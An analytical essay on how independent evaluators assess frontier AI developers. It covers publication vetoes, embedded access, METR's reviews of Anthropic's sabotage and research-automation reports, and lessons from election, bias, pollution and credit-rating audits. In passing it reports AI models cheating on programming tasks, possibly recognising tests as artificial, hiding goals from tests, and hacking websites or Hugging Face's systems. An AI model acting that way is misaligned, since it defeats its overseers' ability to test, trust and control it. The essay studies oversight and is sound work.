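In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said publicly that evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. The proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

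The two companies' positions may have changed during the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

The story relies on unnamed sources, but the companies' replies, which Stan summarises, confirm part of it. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said new evaluators must let it review and approve their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports and said it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

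A right to approve a report restricts the evaluator more than a right to remove details from it. When a developer removes details, the evaluator can still state its conclusion but may be unable to show why it is true. If the developer must approve the whole report, the evaluator can't publish any conclusion the developer rejects, so readers can't treat the absence of a critical report as good news. Anthropic's explanation for requiring its sign-off is reasonable for factual mistakes, but it could correct those by sending comments. The rule also applies to newcomers, who are the most likely to bring a different outlook to a field whose members worry about monoculture.

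Redactions can remove information that readers need to judge risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs for that judgement. Anthropic, for example, cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the October assessment. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four developers, which then approved the non-public information it could disclose. METR could use everything it had seen to form its judgement, including undisclosed information, so readers could not fully check that judgement.

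In September OpenAI published principles for its assessors that include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible for a security weakness that attackers could exploit. But if it runs past a model's release, customers will have decided whether to use the model before they can read the finding.

### The terms OpenAI agreed in November

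OpenAI's November announcement includes protocols for scope, a secure workplace, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. The evaluators' announcements show how some of these work in practice. Apollo's terms come from its statements quoted by Mowshowitz, and the other terms come from Transluce.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records in the first stage | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
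| What OpenAI can keep out of the public report | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

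These terms are better than the ones Reuters described in early October, because OpenAI can't block a report for being critical. Their biggest weakness is that Transluce can't publish results about internal models. If it found serious deception only in an unreleased model, it could not include that in its public report. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would still find out because it receives the complete findings, but the public would depend on the committee to act.

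OpenAI also controls how evaluators use what its employees tell them. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but an employee's warning may reach readers only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

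Employees may hesitate to warn evaluators. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might notice concerns that nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

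In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz also concludes that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but credits it for voluntarily admitting credible evaluators. Both judgements seem right. Election observers would have had firmer grounds to refuse such terms, because the Declaration of Principles does not let a host government influence who serves on a mission, whereas OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. According to Transluce, OpenAI can screen the team for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are narrower grounds than a government might want.

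### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October 2026. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with METR, an outside AI safety organisation.

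Critics see the dismissals as a warning about the company. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the risks of letting AI companies do so.

OpenAI and its critics could both be right. The researchers may have broken a rule, and the rule may have kept evidence of danger from an evaluator that needed it. To judge the case, an outsider would have to know what the researchers shared, whether METR already had permission to see it, and whether they first tried to raise it inside the company. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in the rule, because a company can't protect its secrets if each employee decides alone what to send out.

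Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they make an embedded evaluator's work harder. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs are likely to volunteer less, so an evaluator can no longer take a lack of complaints as a sign that employees have none. OpenAI still announced METR as an embedded evaluator about six weeks later.

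### The prospect of future access

A developer can also influence a report, without threatening anyone, by deciding which assessors may come back. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI began in early December and should end around mid-January. Both intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the next assessment.

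An evaluator without a right to return can't promise to check whether the developer fixed a problem, or whether the next model is better or worse. Even a government institute may lack that right. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Three days later, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company. Anthropic's refusal shows how much access depends on the company's choice, though nothing suggests that it was punishing the institute for a harsh report.

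### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research thinks embedded evaluators can overcome many of these limits, as do Charnock and colleagues, who point out that a developer can show evaluators material on its premises that is too sensitive to send elsewhere. Evaluators can also see how safeguards work in practice, follow up surprises and investigate incidents faster because they already know the systems. METR's three weeks at Anthropic support at least part of this argument, since METR attacked a monitoring system that outsiders could not have tested in the released product.

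Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. They say a developer that refuses a request should give the evaluator a specific reason. They also want the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. If developers accepted these terms, evaluators could answer many questions that a short, narrow visit leaves open.

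Continuous access would make dependence worse, though. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices, using its equipment and mixing with its staff, may come to share its view of which risks are serious, as repeat visitors may have done in the factory audits. Charnock and colleagues note that on-site inspection is common in banking, nuclear power and meat production. But inspectors in those industries have legal authority to be on site, while an embedded evaluator can stay only as long as its contract allows.

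Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a different objection in its title and addresses how to ensure that the results of outside access are useful. An evaluator could sit beside a developer's engineers for months without running a test whose results would differ between a safe model and a dangerous one. Readers might then mistake a long visit for strong evidence.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a method that helps settle in advance how much access an evaluator needs. The developer states specific safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove each one. At OpenAI, one of the four claims Apollo is examining is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single documented attempt would disprove it. To verify it, Apollo would need records covering nearly all internal use and a reliable way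 to recognise an attempt in them. However, an evaluator using this method may never examine a danger about which the developer makes no claim.

### Who controls the machines

An evaluator may design every test and still depend on someone else for the resources to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "design authority", which is control over what to test and how, from "infrastructure authority", which is control over the computing power, data, funding and access to models that the tests need. The paper examines 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and the roles of ten national and regional institutes in three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes.

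Assessors who designed tests but did not control the infrastructure for running them were never more than partly independent. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, researchers from Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, built tools and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. Across the network, whose members are mostly rich, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, so a shortage of resources in Africa does not fully explain this division of work.

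The finding partly follows from Adan and colleagues' definition of independence, which requires freedom from undue influence and the ability to run tests, repeat them and continue them over time. An evaluator that borrows its machines will struggle to meet that definition however honest it is. The sample is also small and limited to projects with enough public documentation. Even so, the distinction fits the embedded evaluators well, since they have better access to the infrastructure but don't control it. METR chooses what to investigate within OpenAI's training run, but OpenAI owns the run and the records and has the authority to end the visit.

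### Protecting secrets without a veto

Developers have good reasons for some limits. A rival could save months of work by learning how a company trains its models, and evaluators who work on-site will see such things, by accident or on purpose. Attackers could use a detailed account of a weakness in a monitoring system. Charnock and colleagues also mention the time assessments take from other work, and developers' fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties with legal consequences. This fear deserves less sympathy, since uncovering improprieties is part of what the public wants from an evaluator.

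Developers can address most of these concerns without controlling the verdict. They can vet evaluators, keep sensitive material on-site and require evaluators to wait before moving to a competitor. A short, fixed delay before publication gives the company time to repair a weakness that attackers could exploit. Charnock and colleagues propose a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, with the evaluator free to say whether a redaction is material to its conclusions. The developer could then hide the details of a training method, but the evaluator could still tell readers that its main conclusion rests on evidence they can't see.

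Even when an evaluator discloses redactions, readers have to trust its description of what is missing. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back might describe a serious cut as minor. Sending the full report to a body that can compare the two versions reduces this risk, provided that the body is willing to object. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will be able to make this comparison for Transluce's findings. Charnock and colleagues also propose escalating especially serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight fails.

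When essential evidence is missing, the evaluator needs to be able to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo may soon need to do this. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo said it might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. If Apollo reported only that it had found no subversion, that could be true and still leave readers overconfident. Apollo has said its reports will include the questions it could not assess.

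A finding of insufficient evidence is more convincing if the evaluator published its requirements in advance, as ODIHR did in 2021. The finding also has to have negative consequences for the developer, because if customers and officials treat it as a pass, a developer that expects to fail will do better by withholding the evidence.

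## How strict AI evaluators have been so far

No published evidence shows that an AI evaluator has given a frontier developer a lenient verdict, but the record is so thin that leniency could be common without anyone being able to show it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the most detailed public record of an evaluator judging a developer's case. METR published only about five between October 2025 and November 2026, while Kelley's team had more than 600 election missions to compare.

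This falls far short of a proper test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose evaluators accept a developer's conclusion in 50% of reports when they have nothing to gain from the developer, and in 70% of equally flawed reports when they do. A researcher would need about 93 reports of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### No pass mark and little hindsight

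Evaluators have no shared pass mark. In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by one of its models was "very low but not negligible", but METR's review gave no probability. One reader might take the phrase to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance, and another a one-in-a-million chance.

The standards also change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rewrote two of its risk thresholds before its August 2026 report. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. An evaluator applying the new threshold could therefore honestly pass a model that might have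 failed under the old one.

Later events seldom show who was right. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After ten years without one, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises only from 50% to 52%, because ten years without a catastrophe are likely either way.

Anthropic's August report raised the company's February rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low". Filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, though Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections in February, so the correction isn't evidence of whether METR was too lenient. But it shows that a company can publish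 a risk rating without knowing about a large gap in its own safeguards, and an evaluator that relies on the company's account would probably miss the gap too.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many assessments were never published. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of several of METR's reviews. But for the two in spring 2026, it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if either had not been published. If a contract keeps the whole assessment secret, outsiders can't tell that it was vetoed.

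### Adapting Kelley's method to AI reports

Kelley's comparison of an observer group's findings with its verdict would still be useful for AI, with some changes:

1. One coder reads only the summary and conclusion of an evaluator's report and records two verdicts. One is whether the evaluator accepts the developer's conclusion about the risk, and the other is whether it thinks the developer's evidence supports that conclusion.
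2. A second coder, who has not seen the summary, lists the problems described in the body and scores how serious each one is.
3. The coders record any evidence the evaluator added from elsewhere, such as its own tests.
4. Once there are enough reports, researchers check whether equally serious problems receive kinder verdicts when the developer pays, or when the evaluator is waiting to hear about its next contract.

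The coders need to record two verdicts from each review of a risk report, one on the document and one on the danger, because a developer can make a bad argument for a true conclusion. In an election report, by contrast, the findings and the verdict both concern the election.

The second coder also has to ignore the evaluator's own labels for how serious a problem is. METR calls a problem "critical" if it is severe enough that METR significantly disagrees with the developer's key conclusion, and "significant" if it creates real uncertainty without affecting that conclusion. Under these definitions, an evaluator that was too lenient about the conclusion would label no problem critical. Its labels would then match its verdict, so comparing the two would not reveal the leniency.

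### METR's review of the sabotage report

Anthropic argued in its sabotage report that Claude Opus 4.6, a model already in public use, was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own against its developers' wishes. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, a small team received the full text on 11 February 2026, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. The team also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It judged that publishing the five passages would have some drawbacks for Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk, though Anthropic could safely have published part of one.

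METR's first main objection was that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour might not be sensitive enough, because the model could have recognised them as artificial. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, the model cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks. METR's second main objection was that Anthropic had offered very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own.

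After Anthropic revised its report, METR reviewed the new version and dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, but its overall verdict stayed the same. The two significant objections it dropped were that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of dangerous goals, and that it had not spelled out which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

METR recommends reading the original review. This is good advice because a developer can get an objection dropped either by supplying evidence or by deleting the sentence that prompted it. The updated review lists the dropped objections in an appendix, so outsiders can compare the two versions, but its summary and ratings reflect only the revised report.

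The table counts METR's ratings of Anthropic's claims in both versions, and in the updated review of another report that it published in May.

| | Sabotage, original | Sabotage, updated | Automated research, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Agree | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Mostly agree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disagree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims with significant problems in the reasoning | 8 | 7 | 3 |

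METR rejected none of the claims. In the original sabotage review, it found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight claims but still agreed or mostly agreed with seven of them. It was uncertain about the eighth, which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

This looks like the gap Kelley found in election reports, but it differs in two important ways. METR put its main criticisms in the summary, where a hurried reader would see them, whereas the observers' summaries tended to leave criticism out. METR also explained why it accepted a conclusion that Anthropic had argued for badly. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident otherwise.

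A few weeks of public use without a visible incident are fairly good evidence that a model can't do something spectacular. They are weaker evidence against sabotage, since a model that was good at hiding its behaviour could produce the same record. There is no such evidence for a model the public can't use. Anthropic's August report covers an internal system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than the company's best released model at the time and which it has no plans to release. An evaluator of a model like that would have to depend much more on the developer's own case.

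### The survey of 16 employees

METR's May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted that the risk from models automating research was very low, but not that the section had adequately supported this claim. That section of the February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. As the review points out, someone who chose it could have meant anything from 0% to just under 50%. An answer of 40% would do little to show that the risk was very low.

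Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never actually said so. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR also questioned whether the survey supported the conclusion. A model that can't replace researchers might still run all their experiments while people choose the direction, and this could speed up progress dangerously. METR was therefore "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

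In its updated review, METR expected Anthropic to state that one person had not directly answered the question and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. In return, METR dropped one significant and one minor objection. These corrections make the description of the survey more accurate but do not make the survey better evidence, and METR still judged that the section did not support its conclusion.

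METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have rated some of these problems "critical". This confirms that its ratings depend partly on what it already believes about the risk, so a researcher who used them to look for leniency would be relying partly on the conclusion they were trying to test.

### What METR had to take on trust

The survey also shows how much a reviewer depends on the developer's account. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR criticised Anthropic for playing down the five worrying answers, but repeated that all five people had later changed their minds. METR reported only in its next review that one of them had not. It had asked good questions but passed on a mistake because it was working from Anthropic's summary, not the employees' replies.

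METR had warned of this weakness when it announced its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered two earlier models. It said it had assumed that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to do so. But a favourable review that assumes good faith can't help readers who doubt the developer's good faith, and they need an outside review the most.

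Such reviews can still improve a developer's work. METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers both accepted the company's risk rating while doubting some of the evidence. According to Anthropic, the pilot led it to substantially revise its account of how models might cause harm, and supported training changes meant to make models' written reasoning easier to monitor.

METR's reviews vary considerably in depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Two weeks later, METR published its review of another section of the same report, which used extensive private data from the company. A count of favourable and critical reviews would give the two equal weight.

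That November review is the best evidence so far that close access doesn't make METR more lenient, because METR's team had employee-like access to Anthropic by then and still thought the company had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR has disputed Anthropic's evidence, and now possibly whether the company has crossed a threshold, but in the three 2026 reviews where it rated the risk, it never said publicly that a model was more dangerous than Anthropic said.

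### Assessments by people Anthropic did not invite

If METR were very lenient, uninvited reviewers would probably reach harsher conclusions. Two assessments of Anthropic's work give a little evidence on this.

The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined whether the model could replace the rare expertise needed to make a new chemical or biological weapon. Using only public evidence, its reviewers agreed with Anthropic that this was unlikely, but noted that the conclusion relied on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. They estimated that human participants in one automated test of biological design had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's abilities. They were most concerned that Anthropic had apparently not had any outside group check this part of its assessment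 before release.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was harder on Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had argued that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. Mowshowitz replied that in one of its evaluations a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, and that nobody noticed until a later review. Mowshowitz also rejected the claim that the report's eight routes to disaster were enough to cover the danger, and thought that even someone who accepted Anthropic's main arguments should rate the risk "low" rather than "very low", the rating Anthropic chose.

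Neither of these reviewers thought Anthropic's final rating was plainly wrong, which makes gross leniency by METR somewhat less likely. This support is weak, because METR and both reviewers depended largely on evidence that Anthropic had selected, and Mowshowitz admitted that an outsider would struggle to evaluate many of the claims. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the whole August report, but according to The Next Web it had not.

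### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City has tried a more formal system for AI hiring tools. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use some of these tools to have an independent auditor check them for race and sex bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of possible discrimination.

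Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, a test that the city's rules define narrowly. A company that gives a tool's score no more weight than other criteria can conclude that it needs no audit.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 of them, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might be breaking it, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might not use such a tool.

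Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results also had an obvious reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. The public record could therefore look too good even if the auditors did every calculation honestly.

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools, and concluded in *Auditing Work* that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

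Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

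METR's reviews are more informative than most of these bias audits because METR explains which arguments it found weak and why. But the New York law at least specifies what every audit must calculate. Frontier developers have similar discretion over whether to commission an assessment, and there is no shared calculation for those assessments and no public list of which ones should exist.

### Whether the strictness will last

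METR's criticisms of Anthropic show that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings about a developer and be invited back. But they come from one nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies and cover one developer that chose to be reviewed. METR rated the risk low every time it gave a rating, so Anthropic never had to choose between accepting METR's verdict and releasing a profitable model.

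Those conditions are changing. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest heavily in evaluation, and other firms will want a share of that market. The rating agencies had decades of good reputation when Fitch's growth gave their clients another choice, and some evidence suggests that their ratings became higher and less informative. AI evaluators have much shorter records to protect. If an evaluator published a review disputing a developer's rating of a dangerous model while its contract was up for renewal, that would be much stronger evidence of independence than another critique of a survey.

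## Designs that take choice and payment away from the assessed party

An evaluator has less to fear from publishing a harsh report if the developer does not decide who gets the next contract. Few industries have tried this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors hired by the party they audit. They had just tested such a reform on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and their experiment is still the best evidence on the subject.

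### Pollution audits in Gujarat before the experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996. Each year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to send an audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the plant's air and water pollution. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for false reports. A plant that sent in no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

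But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and the prices suggest that many plants were not paying for real measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board considered the audits useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

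### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
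- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These colleges never audited plants of this kind, so they were not competing with the auditors.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy.

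To measure accuracy, the researchers gave each auditor a score for every pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the back-check readings for that pollutant. If an auditor reported 120, the back-check found 180 and *s* was 100, the score would be −0.6. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

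### More honest reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been warned that this could happen. For particulate air pollution, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because such readings attract less attention than ones that look too good.

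| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report that a plant met the limit when working under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

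About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the team's own research network, reports a 28% reduction. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. However, they had reason to think the high readings were genuine.

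The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts that followed honest reports, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. An honest report on an AI developer might similarly change little if nobody would penalise the company for its findings.

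### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes because the sample was too small to test each one alone, but it offers some clues. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, so the bonus probably helped. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too.

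Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the package depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the readings, or accept a bribe from the plant. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors known for leniency would have kept attracting clients despite the back-checks. Even with random assignment, the old fee would not have covered the measurements. This is a reason to expect little from OpenAI's promise that assessors' pay never depends on their results, because the promise adopts only one part of the package and OpenAI still chooses the assessors.

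Back-checks also work best on auditors who make many visits. If an auditor invents the readings on nine visits, and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. For an AI evaluator that completes two assessments a year, the chance over a year would be 36% at the same rate. A fund for AI evaluation would therefore have to repeat a much larger share of the work to match the 87%.

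### The reform after the experiment

The board approved the changes in 2012 and introduced a revised scheme in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie. 3ie funds studies of development programmes and helped pay for the experiment. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants pay a fixed price, and academic experts are supposed to recheck some of the work. 3ie attributes the reform partly to unusual local conditions: the court was supervising the scheme, citizens were protesting about pollution, and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system did not work.

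Later evidence is less encouraging. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 of the audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that only six estimated a plant's total emissions, and that five of those six calculated them incorrectly. Some air readings in the audits did not match those from the board's inspections and automatic monitors. The board had not asked auditors about the missing figures, and it did not publish the audit reports.

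These findings show that an independently assigned auditor can still produce a poor report, and that a regulator can still ignore it. They do not prove that auditors had gone back to writing flattering reports, because the mismatches could have been in either direction and the reports covered large sites, such as refineries and power stations, that the experiment had left out. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might fade after the two years they studied, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

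In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that call for random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave the fees to later guidelines, and one clause mentions audits that a project's owner assigns. If owners can use that clause to pick their auditors, the national scheme will lack the part of the Gujarat reform that stopped plants from doing so.

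### Skilled-person reviews and industry levies

Other arrangements take away only some of the assessed party's control. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or other regulated firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases. This arrangement's main advantage over current practice in AI is that the firm cannot avoid a review by declining to invite anyone. A regulator with this power could have ordered an investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, instead of relying on OpenAI to let investigators in. But an expert whom the firm appoints may still hope for more work from it, and a review that follows a warning sign may come too late.

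American public companies must pay a levy to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues take this as a model for AI because the companies can't refuse to pay. The levy makes the Board independent of any one company, but it doesn't make the auditors independent, because each company still hires and pays its own.

Drug regulation goes further because manufacturers can't take a rejected drug to a more lenient reviewer, although since 1992 they have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. They also run the clinical trials themselves, so the agency still depends on evidence the companies produce. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the health effects of air pollution, avoids this problem by commissioning its own research with money from the American government and vehicle makers.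 Separate committees, independent of the sponsors, oversee the research and review the results.

A voluntary fund gives the assessor weaker protection. Meta set up an irrevocable trust with an initial $130 million to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the trust needs occasional top-ups, so the board's long-term survival depends on the company it judges. If an AI developer gave an evaluator a similar endowment, the evaluator would be fairly safe from pressure at first and less so as the money ran down.

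### The proposal to assign credit-rating agencies

After the financial crisis, the United States came close to ending issuers' free choice of rating agency for structured products, the bundles of loans at the centre of the crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a board, made up mostly of investor representatives, that would assign an agency to give each product its first rating. Issuers would still have paid for that rating, and could have bought more from agencies of their choice. The board would have judged the agencies' accuracy and could have given more work to the better ones.

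Negotiators from the two houses of Congress removed the board from the final Dodd-Frank Act. They instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to study the idea and set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never created the board. Opponents had argued that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved, and that agencies with guaranteed work would compete less on quality.

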